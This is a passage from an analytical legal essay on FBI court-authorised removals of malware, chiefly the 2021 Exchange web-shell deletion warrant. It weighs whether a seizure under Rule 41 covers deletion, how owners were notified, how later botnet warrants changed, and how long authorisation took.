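The government tried to make the work easier for such firms. In the second week of March the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, set up a temporary task force for the Exchange attacks, called a Unified Coordination Group. It consisted of the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, with support from the National Security Agency. According to the White House (2021), companies first joined a meeting of the group's leaders on 15 March. The group discussed how many servers still lacked the repair, what attackers were doing with them and how to track both.

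The government also asked Microsoft for something simple that small businesses could use. Microsoft released a one-click tool the same Monday, so it had presumably started work before the meeting. The tool protected a server against the attack, scanned it for signs of a break-in and tried to fix what it found.

A week later the National Security Council announced that people had downloaded the tool more than 25,000 times and that the number of vulnerable systems had fallen by 45 percent as a result (Tucker, 2021). The tool surely helped, but it probably did not cause the whole drop, since Microsoft's count of servers without the repair had already fallen from 100,000 on 9 March to 82,000 on 12 March, before the tool existed. The 45 percent is also a drop in the number of servers that attackers could still break into, which could have fallen to zero with every web shell still in place.

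The White House closed the group on 19 April, citing "vastly increased patching and reduction in victims". In its statement, it credited the companies with speeding up the one-click tool and said their involvement set a precedent for later incidents. It also praised a method CISA had devised for counting exposed servers. It said the FBI and the Justice Department had used their industry contacts and legal powers to work out the scale of the damage quickly, but its example came from SolarWinds, a separate case in which Russian intelligence had tampered with widely used network software.

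Officials told the GAO auditors much the same. They said the Exchange group had involved companies more fully than earlier groups had, which made the response more efficient, but they complained that sharing information was often slow and difficult. The House Oversight Democrats (2022) published extracts from the full report, including a passage in which officials from two agencies blamed restrictions on what they could share. All of this is the agencies' assessment of their own work, which the auditors gathered largely from interviews and the agencies' reviews.

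It is also hard to tell how much the group contributed to the warrant. The FBI was a member, and a company may well have supplied the list of infected servers, but prosecutors blacked out the supplier's name.

### The list of 31 March

The affidavit that Lowery and McIntyre made public starts from a list of web shells that had been identified on servers that appeared to be in the United States. On 31 March a "public scan" found that hundreds of them were still there. This probably means that somebody requested each address over the internet to see whether the web shell was still in place. The scan covered only web shells already on the list, so it could not find any that the FBI did not know about, and the warrant would not reach those either.

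The agent gave two reasons why most of the remaining owners were unlikely to act: the web shells were hard to find because each had its own file name and path, and some owners lacked the skill to remove them. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because all the web shells that the FBI deleted were in one folder, system_web, which Microsoft had mentioned on 2 March. The FBI (2021) told companies that each file name was a unique string of eight characters, so an owner who searched for the names on Microsoft's list, such as web.aspx or help.aspx, would have found nothing. But the joint warning of 10 March told owners to look in that folder for any .aspx file and mentioned random eight-character names. An owner who read the warning closely could have found the file in minutes.

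Lack of skill, the second reason, and lack of attention therefore probably explain more. By the end of March, most owners who could clean their servers had done so. The rest had missed or misunderstood four weeks of warnings. The agent described those warnings as a public awareness campaign, and the published text does not mention any attempt to contact the listed owners individually. This matters for the argument over delayed notice, although the blacked-out passages might mention such an attempt.

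The FBI also had the passwords. The agent explained that the government could remove the web shells "by using those passwords", but prosecutors blacked out the sentence that would show how it got them. They may have come from Hafnium's own servers, since Microsoft had noted that the group worked mainly from rented servers in the United States, which American investigators can search with an ordinary warrant. They may also have come from a security company that had examined infected servers.

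Wherever the FBI got the passwords, it may not have needed many. Unit 42 used passwords to tell clusters of attacks apart, which only works if attackers use the same password on many servers. Anyone who learns a shared password can open every web shell that uses it, so a few passwords may have been the closest thing to a control point in the Exchange attack.

The agent also had to link the web shells to a crime, which was easier than linking them to a particular group, as the agent seems to have done. The published text notes that the web shells dated from before Microsoft's announcement on 2 March, but the FBI's conclusion, which follows, is redacted. In April 2021 the Department of Justice referred only to "one early hacking group". In 2026 it connected the cleaned computers with Hafnium, and an indictment alleges that web shells of this kind were specific to Hafnium at the time.

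The date alone would not have proved that, because Unit 42 saw evidence of several groups before 2 March. The shared folder, the style of the file names and the passwords were probably better evidence. As with VPNFilter, the judge did not have to settle the question.

### One command for each file

The warrant lists the web shells by web address, though prosecutors blacked out the owners' domain names and the file names. A page's web address corresponds to a location on the server's disk, so the FBI could use each full address to find both the server to connect to and the exact file to delete.

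For each web shell on the list, the agent proposed the following steps:

1. Connect to the web shell at its address and enter the password.
2. Copy the web shell, to keep as evidence.
3. Send a command through the web shell that makes the server delete that one file.

The command was a single line consisting of "del /f", the standard Windows instruction to delete a file even if it is marked read-only, followed by the file's location. In the example in the FBI's notice to companies, the file was called CEzmlYXD.aspx. The FBI did not have to leave any software on the server. It did not need to break in through the original flaws, so the method worked even on servers with Microsoft's repair. The FBI was also using the hackers' tool just as the hackers did. The third step is the one whose legality lawyers dispute.

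According to the agent, the FBI had tried the command on its own server, where it deleted the web shell without affecting other files or services. FBI technicians had evaluated the code, and the FBI had briefed an outside expert "to ensure the code would not adversely affect the victim computers". Prosecutors did not release the expert's name or any record of the expert's opinion, and a briefing is less than an independent test. The agent described one trial on one server, while the real servers ran different versions of Exchange in configurations that the FBI had not seen.

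A trial on a single server was probably enough for this command. Deleting one named file is a very small change, and a legitimate program is unlikely to depend on a file that hackers added a few weeks earlier. The main danger was a mistake in the file name, but then the command would most likely have found nothing to delete. If the FBI had also wanted to install Microsoft's patch, a trial on one server would have been much weaker evidence, because a faulty update can stop a mail system from working.

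The warrant barred the FBI from taking other content or altering how the servers worked. Nothing technical stopped agents from opening the victims' mailboxes through the web shells, so owners had to rely on the warrant's wording and on the agents obeying it.

The warrant covered only servers in the United States. The FBI located them using their public domain registration records and databases that match internet addresses to places. Neither method is exact, and the agent wrote only that the servers were "presumptively" American. If any were abroad, the FBI would have run commands on computers the warrant did not cover. The published papers do not describe any further check.

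### Fourteen days and an e-mail

The agent asked for fourteen days to carry out the search, starting on or about 9 April. The FBI wanted to work at any hour so that the hackers would have less chance of noticing and responding. It also asked the court to seal the papers and to let it postpone telling the owners until 9 May or until it no longer needed the delay, whichever came first.

Secrecy mattered because hackers who learned of the plan could have renamed the web shells or changed the passwords, making the FBI's list useless. The agent thought telling individual owners carried the same risk. During the delay, the FBI could still warn particular victims, and could share what it learned with companies or foreign governments to limit the damage.

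The FBI used little of the time it had. It dated the operation to 13 April, and on the same day Lowery and McIntyre asked the court to unseal most of the papers. They argued that the hackers could no longer interfere with the operation because it was over, and that publication would help the government notify some of the victims.

For a remote search, the rules require only reasonable efforts to get the warrant and receipt to the owner, by any means likely to reach that person. The FBI did not know who ran many of these servers and could not reasonably send anyone a sealed warrant, so it planned to combine publication with e-mail. If an owner's domain registration listed a contact, the FBI would e-mail that contact from an official FBI address. If the registration hid the contact, the FBI would e-mail a company likely to have it, such as the owner's internet provider, and ask it to pass the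 message on.

This was quick and easy, but it was not guaranteed to reach the owners. Contact details in registration records are often old, and an owner who had ignored a month of warnings might also ignore an unexpected e-mail from the FBI, or take it for a fraud. Some of the messages probably went to the mail servers that the hackers had broken into. The Department of Justice said only that the FBI was "attempting" to notify all the owners, and did not say how many it reached. Its press release therefore served as part of the legal notice as well as publicity.

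### What the FBI left on the servers

The prosecutors blacked out every count in the affidavit, so the only public figure is "hundreds". The Department of Justice used it for computers and the FBI for web shells, and these counts may differ because one server can hold several web shells. The operation was small compared with the whole attack, since even 999 servers would be about 3 percent of the 30,000 American organisations in KrebsOnSecurity's early estimate.

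The Department of Justice said the operation had successfully copied and removed the remaining web shells, but the FBI wrote that it had removed certain web shells "from as many systems as it was able to", which suggests that some attempts failed. A server might have been switched off that day, for example, or its owner might have cleaned it since 31 March.

The FBI did not install Microsoft's patch, so unpatched servers remained vulnerable after the operation. Anyone could break in again through the same flaws and plant a new web shell, and by then criminals all over the world knew how. Microsoft released patches for more Exchange flaws on 13 April. The Department of Justice and the FBI both stressed that the timing was a coincidence, but the new patches gave the same owners more work.

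The FBI also did not look for anything else the hackers had installed. A group that had been inside a server since January could have stolen passwords, created accounts and moved to other computers on the network, and the joint warning of 10 March had described hackers doing all of this. Deleting the web shell would not keep out an intruder who already had another way in.

The operation also covered only one group's web shells. Unit 42 had found that more than one cluster of attackers had attacked some victims, so a server could still have had another group's web shell after the FBI removed Hafnium's. The FBI may have had no addresses or passwords for the other groups' web shells. The Department of Justice did not explain why the operation covered only one group. It referred owners to Microsoft's guidance and the warning of 10 March, which were largely the same instructions they had not managed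 to follow in March.

Each deletion helped by removing a working back door that a hacker could otherwise have used that day. But an owner who read only that the FBI had cleaned the server might easily have thought it was now safe.

The operation did not stop the hackers either. In July 2025, more than four years later, the Justice Department announced the first arrest, that of Xu Zewei, by Italian police at the request of the United States. An indictment in the Southern District of Texas, the district that had issued the Exchange warrant, charged him and Zhang Yu over the Hafnium attacks and other break-ins that went on until June 2021, two months after the FBI's operation. Italy extradited Xu in April 2026. *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker* (Greig, 2026) reported that Zhang was still at large in October 2026, when the State Department offered $10 million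 for information on where he was.

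## Whether a search warrant allows the FBI to delete files

Rule 41 lets agents with a remote-search warrant "seize or copy" stored information, but does not mention deleting it. In the Exchange operation the FBI deleted files on hundreds of private servers. The legal scholar James Dempsey, whom Edgar quotes, thought the government had "crossed a Rubicon". The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group's Malicious Code* (2021) that earlier operations had typically targeted only the hackers' own control servers.

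The government's case for the deletion has five steps:

1. The web shells were tools of a crime, and a judge may let agents seize such tools.
2. A web shell is a file, and the remote-search rule covers stored information.
3. Deleting a file after copying it is a way of seizing it.
4. The servers were damaged computers in five or more districts, as the botnet part of the rule requires.
5. The FBI could tell the owners late, because early notice might have warned the hackers.

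The agent gave little justification for treating deletion as part of a seizure. In the affidavit that prosecutors attached to the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), the agent wrote that the warrant would allow the government to seize and copy the web shells "and to delete" them. An attachment headed "Particular Things to be Seized" contains the permission to send the delete commands. The judge who signed the warrant therefore accepted deletion as a kind of seizure, without any published argument for that view.

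### Taking a file by deleting it

Joel Schwarz, a former cybercrime prosecutor, criticized this step in Bloomberg Law soon after the operation. He argued that Rule 41 exists to help investigators gather evidence, not to disrupt crime or clean computers, and that a web shell is itself evidence. He also pointed out that agents who only wanted evidence would have had enough long before they reached their hundredth server, since they would have learned very little from each new web shell.

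He is right about the purpose. Nobody needed hundreds of near-identical files for a trial, and the agent wrote that the aim was to stop hackers from using them. But Rule 41 has always covered more than evidence. The standard application form also has boxes for contraband and for property that someone used, or meant to use, in a crime. Police who seize drugs do not have to show that a jury needs to see every bag. Alex Iftimie, a former national security official at the Justice Department, made the same comparison in *No Server Left Behind* (Lawfare, 2021) and argued that the power to seize had never meant only the power to copy.

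The wording of the rule supports his argument. It lists seizing and copying separately, so seizing presumably means more than making a copy. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court defined the seizure of property as a "meaningful interference" with someone's possession of it, and deleting a file interferes with possession almost completely. Police who seize drugs still have them afterward, whereas a deleted file is gone. The FBI's copies mostly removed that difference in the Exchange case, since a copy of a file is as good as the original.

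The limits of this reading are harder to define. Schwarz imagined the FBI deleting every copy of a film because a foreign government objected to it. That example overlooks some limits. The botnet part of the rule applies only to investigations of computer damage, and a judge would still need probable cause to think the film was connected with a crime. Edgar is more careful. He accepts that the rule is narrow now, but points out that the rule-makers could widen it and that the theory would then cover any code or data a prosecutor thought illegal, such as file-sharing programs and software that helps people get an abortion.

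The history of the amendment partly supports each side. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2015), the judiciary's drafting committee, added the word "venue" to the heading of Rule 41(b) to make clear that this part only identifies which court may hear a request. Leslie Caldwell, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, likewise wrote in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants* (2016) that the amendment would not authorize any search or seizure that the law did not already permit. But she also wrote that without it investigators might be unable to "liberate computers infected with malware". The department had thus publicly described cleaning computers as one use of the rule, and Schwarz notes that 22 senators raised concerns about that use at the time. If Caldwell was right that the amendment added no power, the power to delete has to come from the older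 law of seizure, and she cited no case in which a court had approved deletion.

The government made a fuller argument in December 2023, when it applied to clean routers in the KV botnet, a network that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon used to hide their location. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* quotes a 2015 report in which the rules committee expected investigators to install software remotely on many victims' computers under a single warrant. This is good evidence that the committee did not consider victims' computers off limits to investigators. But the committee was describing software for searching computers, and the quoted passage does not mention repairs.

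The agent also argued that the routers, as well as the malware, were tools of the crime. On this view, the FBI could seize a router without unplugging it, by sending commands that took it out of the hackers' control. The theory could justify more than deletion, which is also its weakness, since almost any change that hinders a hacker could count as seizing the machine. It could even have covered installing Microsoft's patch on the Exchange servers, but the agent wrote in a footnote that the FBI was not asking to install software.

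### Damage from a single file

The botnet part of the remote-search rule applies only to computers that someone has damaged. The FBI agent in the Exchange case wrote that the web shells had impaired the "integrity and availability" of data and programs on the servers. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules had said that "damage" means the same in the rule as in the hacking statute, where any impairment is enough.

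A sceptic can reply that this reading makes the word "damaged" redundant. If one planted file damages a computer, then every infected computer is damaged, and the rule might as well have said "infected". The claim about availability looks especially weak, because a web shell does not stop a server from delivering mail. The KV agent later claimed only an impairment of integrity. In 2024 an FBI agent went further in the *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for one of the warrants against PlugX, a program that Chinese hackers used to steal files from Windows computers. The agent treated an unauthorized infection as a violation in itself and gave no separate account of the damage.

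The government probably has the stronger argument. The statute covers "any impairment" to a system's integrity, and engineers would say that a server has lost its integrity when outsiders can run commands on it without permission. A court would have to go against the statute's plain terms to rule otherwise.

Schwarz applied the same broad reading to the FBI. If deleting data counts as damage, the agents sent a command that intentionally damaged protected computers without the owners' permission, which would be a crime for anyone else. Section 1030(f) of the hacking statute exempts "lawfully authorized" law enforcement activity, but Schwarz replied that a law doesn't authorize an action merely by not forbidding it, and that no court had yet interpreted the exemption. The dispute is circular, because the exemption protects the FBI only if the warrant was valid. His point therefore makes the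 question of seizure more important, but gives no separate reason to think the FBI was wrong.

### Owners whom nobody asked

Techdirt, in *FBI Flexes Rule 41 Powers, Uses Remote Access Technique*, objected that the owners had done nothing worse than run unpatched software. Owners who did not want the government's help had no chance to refuse it.

The government argues that an owner's innocence does not block a warrant. The agent in the KV botnet case cited the Supreme Court decision behind that principle, *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), which concerned a police search of a student newspaper. The police were looking for photographs, so the decision does not settle whether a warrant can be used to fix the owner's property.

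Iftimie, who defended the operation, thought the question of consent was serious. Police do not normally use a warrant to enter a victim's home when they could knock, and the Justice Department's own regulations discourage search warrants against uninvolved third parties if a milder method would work. He also noted that in the 2011 Coreflood operation, the government let victims opt out if they wanted to keep the malware running. Victims could not opt out of the Exchange operation because the FBI deleted the files before they heard about it. He still thought it fell "on the right side of the line", because the hackers were reckless, many of the remaining victims were small firms, the FBI probably had no quick way to reach them all, and a judge had reviewed the plan.

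Bryan Vorndran, the head of the FBI's cyber division, later told a conference that agents had notified thousands of Exchange victims directly, which the published affidavit doesn't mention. According to The Record's *FBI, DOJ defend 'offensive' actions against Chinese, Russian operations*, he said the warnings and notices had cut the number of infected victims to between 7 and 9 percent of the original total. Adam Hickey of the Justice Department called such operations a "last resort" and compared them to going onto an innocent person's land to collect contraband or rescue a kidnapped person.

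Vorndran's account weakens the objection that nobody asked the owners, although he did not say that agents had contacted every owner on the list. It also weakens part of the government's case for secrecy, Hickey's argument that if agents had contacted every owner, the hackers would have learned of the plan and changed their tools. The FBI could have told owners which file to delete without mentioning a warrant, and it had apparently been doing something similar for weeks. Owners had already removed thousands of web shells by then, so the gradual disappearance of a few hundred more would not have looked strange. The argument for acting everywhere at once is more convincing for a connected botnet, because its operators can watch machines drop out and send new instructions to the rest.

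The analogies on both sides tend to leave out inconvenient facts. A news report in a collection at George Washington University likened the operation to police locking doors that criminals had opened. But the FBI had to go in and use the hackers' own password, whereas police can lock a door from the street. *We're From the Government, We're Here to Help*, published on the legal website Just Security, compared the situation to armed bombs on private land. This conveys the danger but overstates the urgency, since the FBI's list came from a scan on 31 March and the operation began nine days later, after a month of public warnings. If the threat had been as immediate as a bomb, the FBI would not have needed a warrant, as the same article acknowledged.

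The Just Security contributor also proposed questions for the government to ask before doing this again, including how far the attack has spread, whether published fixes have already failed to stop it, whether the FBI can identify each infected machine precisely, and what outside testing it has arranged. No law required the government to ask them. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reported that Assistant Attorney General John Demers promised the FBI would use the power "judiciously", but an owner could not enforce that promise in court.

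### Finding the servers and telling the owners

The judge's copy of the warrant gave the address of every web shell, which is about as specific as a warrant can be. Schwarz complained that the warrant did not identify the victims or the places to be searched, but he was reading the public version, in which prosecutors had blacked out the owners' domain names. The warrant covered only the listed files, so Techdirt was wrong to write that the FBI could neutralize anything that met its own definition of a threat.

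Techdirt's objection about location was stronger, because the agent had only inferred where the servers were from address records. Errors in those records hardly matter for the five-district requirement, since the agent could name eight districts and a few mistakes would not have changed the result. They matter more for each individual server, since one wrong record could lead agents to access a computer in another country.

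Calling deletion a seizure adds a requirement for delaying notice. Section 3103a of title 18 lets a judge delay notice, but if the warrant also allows agents to seize stored electronic information, the judge must find a "reasonable necessity" for the seizure. The Exchange agent addressed this in one sentence stating that the necessity existed.

An e-mail to a mailbox that is no longer used would probably still count as a reasonable effort to reach the owner, so the possibility that notice never arrives does not make the warrant invalid. But some of the people with the best reason to complain may never learn that they could. *Government Hacking* (2018), a Yale Law Journal article, reported from a review of unsealed court filings that the government's record on procedural requirements such as notice was "spotty".

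### A dispute without an opponent

Courts usually review the legality of a search when a defendant tries to keep the results out of a trial. That happened after the FBI took over Playpen, a hidden website for images of child sexual abuse, and used software to identify its visitors. The investigation led to more than a hundred arrests, and defence lawyers argued that one magistrate judge could not authorize searches nationwide. Edgar notes that several courts agreed but generally admitted the evidence anyway because the agents had acted in good faith.

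The botnet cases rarely produce a defendant, because the hackers are usually abroad. Xu Zewei, whom Italy extradited in April 2026 over the Hafnium attacks, is an exception, but he would struggle to challenge the deletions. A defendant can normally object only to a violation of his own rights, and Xu would find it hard to claim privacy in servers he is accused of breaking into.

The owners have rights in the servers but little reason to sue, because the FBI deleted a file they did not want and a lawsuit would need some loss, such as a mail server that stopped working. Edgar, a critic of the warrants, wrote in March 2024 that the operations had apparently had no bad effects. The judge who approves a warrant hears only from the government, so nobody at that stage argues that "seize" does not cover deleting files.

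This is one reason critics have turned to Congress. Before the 2016 change, the ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union) asked the rules committee to reject the proposal and let Congress deal with remote searches first. A later ACLU white paper (2026) recommends limits on warrants for electronic information. The ACLU thinks the Constitution should require these limits because electronic information is different from physical property.

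Edgar wrote in 2024 that Congress had given no specific authority for operations like these, and he outlined a law that would. Under his proposal, agents could delete malware only from machines that hackers had taken over, without disrupting the machines' normal work or copying anything else, and they would have to report the results and any mistakes to the court. The Exchange operation would have met most of these conditions. It would have fallen short mainly on oversight, because the FBI briefed the only outside expert, who did not advise the judge.

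### How the warrants changed

The government kept the basic theory after 2021 but changed much of the practice:

| | Exchange, 2021 | KV botnet, 2023 | PlugX, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machines | A list of exact web addresses | Some listed routers, plus other US routers from two makers that answer a command only the malware understands | Any US computer whose malware contacts one particular server |
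| What the FBI may do | Copy and delete the web shells | Delete the malware and change settings to keep the hackers out | Delete the malware |
| Notice to owners | After up to 30 days, by e-mail or through a provider, and by publication | After up to 60 days, through internet providers and by publication | By 11 January 2025, through internet providers and by publication |

The most important change is that the warrant identifies machines by a method instead of a list. The government can argue that the method is more accurate, because a list goes out of date, while a clean router would not respond to the command. But the judge no longer knows how many machines the warrant covers or who owns them. Edgar compares this to general warrants, the open-ended search orders that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. I think the comparison is too strong for a warrant limited to one kind of malware,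 but it would be fair if the warrant described its target more loosely.

The PlugX agent did not mention keeping a copy of the malware from each computer, so the FBI now counted deletion alone as seizure. The Exchange warrant had also forbidden agents to change how the servers worked, except by deleting the web shells. The lists of things to seize in the KV and PlugX warrants have no such sentence, although both agents promised something similar in their affidavits. Owners also waited longer for notice. A judge issued the first PlugX warrant on 28 August 2024, so the owners of the first computers that the FBI cleaned may have waited more than four months.

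In return, the government tested the KV commands more thoroughly and let owners reverse the changes to their settings. The FBI tried the commands on every type of Cisco and Netgear router it had found in the botnet, whereas the Exchange agent had described a test on one server. In 2024, the Justice Department also said that owners of routers under Russian control could undo the FBI's changes to their firewall rules by resetting the router, though they risked a new infection if they kept the default password. Reversible changes protect owners less than Coreflood's opt-out did, because they help only owners who hear about the operation and know how to use a router's settings page.

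By 2026 the FBI was repairing devices as well as removing malware from them. In April the Justice Department announced that agents had reset the settings of TP-Link routers that Russian military intelligence was using to redirect people's internet traffic, and had closed the route the hackers used to get in. Schwarz's objection applies more strongly to these repairs than to deleting a web shell, because preventing the next break-in is further from collecting evidence. Court-authorized cleanups were continuing in November, when the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced the removal of malware from more than a hundred servers.

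### Speed on an untested theory

Agents can reuse a legal theory that nobody contests. On 22 February 2021, about six weeks before the Exchange warrant, an agent in North Carolina swore to the FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) against Emotet, a botnet that spread through spam. Foreign police had replaced a file on an Emotet server so that infected computers would download new encryption keys and a new server list. The agent described this as seizing or copying the old keys and lists, and asked for the warrant only "out of an abundance of caution" in case a court treated the FBI as a partner in the foreign operation. The Exchange agent's paragraphs on damage and on the five districts are nearly identical to those in the Emotet affidavit.

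Repetition made later applications easier still, because a judge who receives a request much like ones already granted has little reason to reconsider what "seize" means. Prosecutors obtained four almost identical warrants for the KV botnet, and the PlugX affidavit supported the ninth in a series of warrants that judges had renewed since August. The agents in both cases swore their affidavits by telephone.

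One contested case could slow these warrants down. If an appeals court held that seizing a file does not include deleting it, the ruling would bind the federal trial courts in its region and give judges elsewhere a reason to hesitate. The government could still apply in another region, since the remote-search rule allows applications in any district where related activity may have occurred. But prosecutors would have to argue that the warrant allows deletion, and the judge would need time to consider the argument. A lawsuit from an owner whose server failed after a deletion might have a similar effect, even if the owner lost.

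A single magistrate judge could also refuse to issue a warrant. After Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge in Houston, refused to authorize a remote search in 2013, the Justice Department asked for a new rule, which took effect more than three years later.

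## How long authorization took, and what made it quick

Lenihan signed the VPNFilter warrant on the day McKeown swore to his affidavit, and the FBI deleted the Exchange web shells within two weeks of the scan that found them still in place. Both operations are known for their speed because of this last stage, but the stages before it took months.

### Where the clock starts

| Case | Starting point | Date | Days to the order |
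|---|---|---|---|
| VPNFilter | The FBI receives the first infected router | 21 August 2017 | 274 |
| VPNFilter | An expert tells the FBI about the backup domain | 9 March 2018 | 74 |
| VPNFilter | Infections surge in Ukraine | 8 May 2018 | 14 |
| VPNFilter | Cisco Talos publishes its findings | 23 May 2018 | Order came 1 day earlier |
| Exchange | DevCore reports the flaws to Microsoft | 5 January 2021 | 94 |
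| Exchange | Microsoft releases its repair | 2 March 2021 | 38 |
| Exchange | A scan finds hundreds of web shells still in place | 31 March 2021 | 9 |
| Exchange | The Justice Department announces the operation | 13 April 2021 | Order came 4 days earlier |

The VPNFilter counts end on 22 May 2018. The Exchange counts end on 9 April 2021, the date from which the agent asked permission to act, so the judge may have signed slightly earlier.

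The courts account for little of the long intervals. The 94 days include eight weeks in which Microsoft knew of the flaws and the public did not, and the FBI could hardly have asked for a warrant against web shells that nobody had told it about. The 274 days include the unexplained gap between August and March.

Authorization time, from when the government could first ask for an order to when it got one, is shorter but harder to determine. For VPNFilter it was at most about 74 days, because the FBI needed little more than the expert's analysis of the domain to make its case. The FBI probably did not need all of that time. Seizing the domain would have alerted the hackers, so until the surge in Ukraine there was a good reason to keep watching. After Cisco Talos decided to publish early, the FBI got its order within two weeks.

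For Exchange, the best estimate of how long authorization took is the nine days after the scan. The government might have been able to apply sooner, since somebody had compiled the list of web shells before the scan checked it. But a warrant in early March would have covered thousands of servers whose owners were about to clean them anyway.

Judges accounted for very little of this time. A faster judge would have saved less than a day in the VPNFilter case. Approval inside the government also takes time, though less visibly. In a review of its work on cyber threats, the Justice Department (2022) noted that several of its 94 prosecutors' offices and the FBI's 56 field offices may be investigating the same hackers at once. It recommended that prosecutors with major international hacking cases consult specialists in Washington. Nobody has published how long such consultation took in either case.

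### Faster and slower operations

Neither case is the fastest known. On about 25 May 2021, six weeks after the Exchange operation, hackers whom Microsoft calls Nobelium began sending e-mails that appeared to come from the US Agency for International Development (USAID). They had taken over the agency's account at a mass-mailing company, and they sent a link to malicious software to thousands of addresses at more than a hundred organisations. On 28 May, about three days after the campaign began and one day after Microsoft published a warning, the government seized the two domains that delivered and controlled the software, according to the Justice Department. It acted under court orders from the Eastern District of Virginia.

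Authorization was still quickest for VPNFilter when measured from public disclosure, because the court issued the order the day before that disclosure. This was possible only because Cisco Talos told law enforcement before it told the public.

Cyclops Blink, the Russian botnet that succeeded VPNFilter, is a closer comparison for the Exchange operation. American and British agencies published a warning about it on 23 February 2022, and the makers of the infected devices offered tools and guidance for removing it. The Justice Department (2022) reported that owners cleaned thousands of devices but that most were still infected by mid-March. On 18 March, a court first authorized the FBI to act. As with Exchange, the authorities issued a warning, waited for owners to act, and then got a warrant to deal with the machines still infected, but this took 23 days instead of 38. Counting from the first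 known attack, though, authorization came much faster for Exchange. It took 96 days from 3 January 2021, compared with more than two and a half years for Cyclops Blink, which had appeared by June 2019.

The table below adds other operations, with the earliest and latest dates that the public papers allow.

| Operation | Starting point | Order or operation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAID e-mails, two domains | Campaign begins, about 25 May 2021 | Seizure, 28 May 2021 | 3 days |
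| Iranian hackers, four domains | Hackers claim an attack, 11 March 2026 | Announcement, 19 March 2026 | 8 days |
| Cyclops Blink | Public warning, 23 February 2022 | First authorization, 18 March 2022 | 23 days |
| KV botnet | Public warning about Volt Typhoon, 24 May 2023 | Affidavit, 6 December 2023 | 196 days |
| PlugX | FBI's count of infected US addresses starts, September 2023 | First warrant, 28 August 2024 | About a year |
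| Flax Typhoon | Researchers find the botnet, July 2023 | Operation, September 2024 | About 14 months |
| TP-Link routers | Hackers active by 2024 | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 15 months or more |
| Kelihos | FBI agent obtains the malware, September 2015 | First warrant, 5 April 2017 | About a year and a half |

Flax Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, used more than 200,000 routers, cameras and video recorders controlled by a Beijing company, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. The date of the operation against this botnet comes from The Record's *FBI says it recently dismantled a second major China-linked botnet* (2024).

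The starting points are not strictly comparable. Some are the dates of public warnings, and the FBI usually knew earlier. It was already trying to reach owners of Cyclops Blink devices, for example, before the warning came out. The choice of starting point matters a lot in the Iranian case, where the Justice Department (2026) connected four websites with Iran's intelligence ministry. The eight days run from the ministry's claim to have attacked an American medical technology company, but the ministry had used another of the four sites, justicehomeland.org, to publish documents stolen from the Albanian government in July 2022. Counted from then, the seizure took more than three and a half years.

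Even so, the two quickest operations in the table both took domain names away from hackers, while those that sent commands to other people's machines took weeks at best and usually months. VPNFilter was quick if measured from the surge in Ukraine. Exchange is the exception, a clean-up of victims' machines that ended about three months after the first attack.

Some recent operations are missing from the table because only their end dates are public. One, in January 2024, targeted a network of hundreds of routers that the Justice Department said both criminals and Russian state hackers had used. MyNewsLA's *Russian Malicious Software Operation Dismantled, Feds in LA Say* (2026) reported another in September, against Sality, a Russian botnet linked to cryptocurrency theft. The government may also have carried out faster operations that it has never announced.

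Seven conditions explain most of the speed in the two main cases.

### 1. The law already covered the act

The judges could rely on existing law. The hacking statute already made it a crime to plant software on a stranger's router or mail server, forfeiture law let a court seize a domain, and the remote-search rule was more than four years old when the agent in the Exchange case relied on it. Deleting the web shells was new, but the agent presented it as a form of seizure, which the rule allowed.

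The FBI was investigating Kelihos, the network of infected computers that passed instructions among themselves, before the rule changed. Elliott Peterson, an FBI agent in Anchorage, downloaded the malware in September 2015, when magistrate judges normally could not authorize a search across many districts. He applied for a warrant four months after the remote-search rule took effect. emptywheel's blog post *The Kelihos Pen Register* (2017) describes his application as the first public use of the rule and suggests that the government published the papers partly to establish the practice.

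The FBI probably wanted to catch the botnet's operator and disable his network at the same time. Peterson named the operator as Peter Levashov, a Russian, who was under arrest in Spain about two days after the application. This motive would explain the timing at least as well as the possibility that the FBI was waiting for the rule.

Without the rule, the law of warrants had a gap, but the government could still act by other legal means, as it did in 2014 with the injunction against Gameover Zeus.

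The botnet part of the rule also applies only if the computers are in at least five districts. In 2023 the FBI asked for a warrant against Snake, spying software that Russia's security service, the FSB, had used since about 2004. Forry's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41* listed eight American computers in exactly five districts. Without the three in Rancho Cordova, California, the FBI would probably have needed a separate warrant in each of the other four districts.

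### 2. Somebody had gathered the evidence beforehand

Both affidavits were short because other people had done most of the work. For VPNFilter, McKeown could rely on two outside experts and a cooperative router owner. The Exchange agent had Microsoft's report and a list of web shells that someone else had compiled. According to the affidavit that Lowery and McIntyre published, customers had also told the FBI which internet addresses the intruders came from.

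Snake took far longer. Forry wrote that the government had been investigating it for nearly 20 years. The malware disguised its messages as ordinary internet traffic, and nobody could read them without software built for the purpose. The FSB also kept rebuilding Snake after researchers exposed it. The FBI could ask a judge for permission to disable it on eight machines only after examining some infected computers with their owners' consent, decrypting the traffic and learning how to send the malware commands.

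The government had only three days to gather evidence in the USAID case, but it had much less to prove. It had to show that a victim's computer fetched malware from one of two domains, and that the software the hackers then installed took its instructions through both. An investigator with one of the e-mails and an infected computer could have established most of that in a day, and Microsoft had already published its own findings.

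The amount of preparation therefore depends on the remedy. To redirect a domain, the government needs to know what the domain does. To send a command to someone else's computer, it also needs to know how the malware will respond and what else on the computer might break.

### 3. There was a control point within a US court's reach

The control point for VPNFilter was the domain toknowall.com, which VeriSign could redirect from Virginia. For the Exchange web shells, it was the passwords, which opened many of the shells, although the FBI still had to access each server separately.

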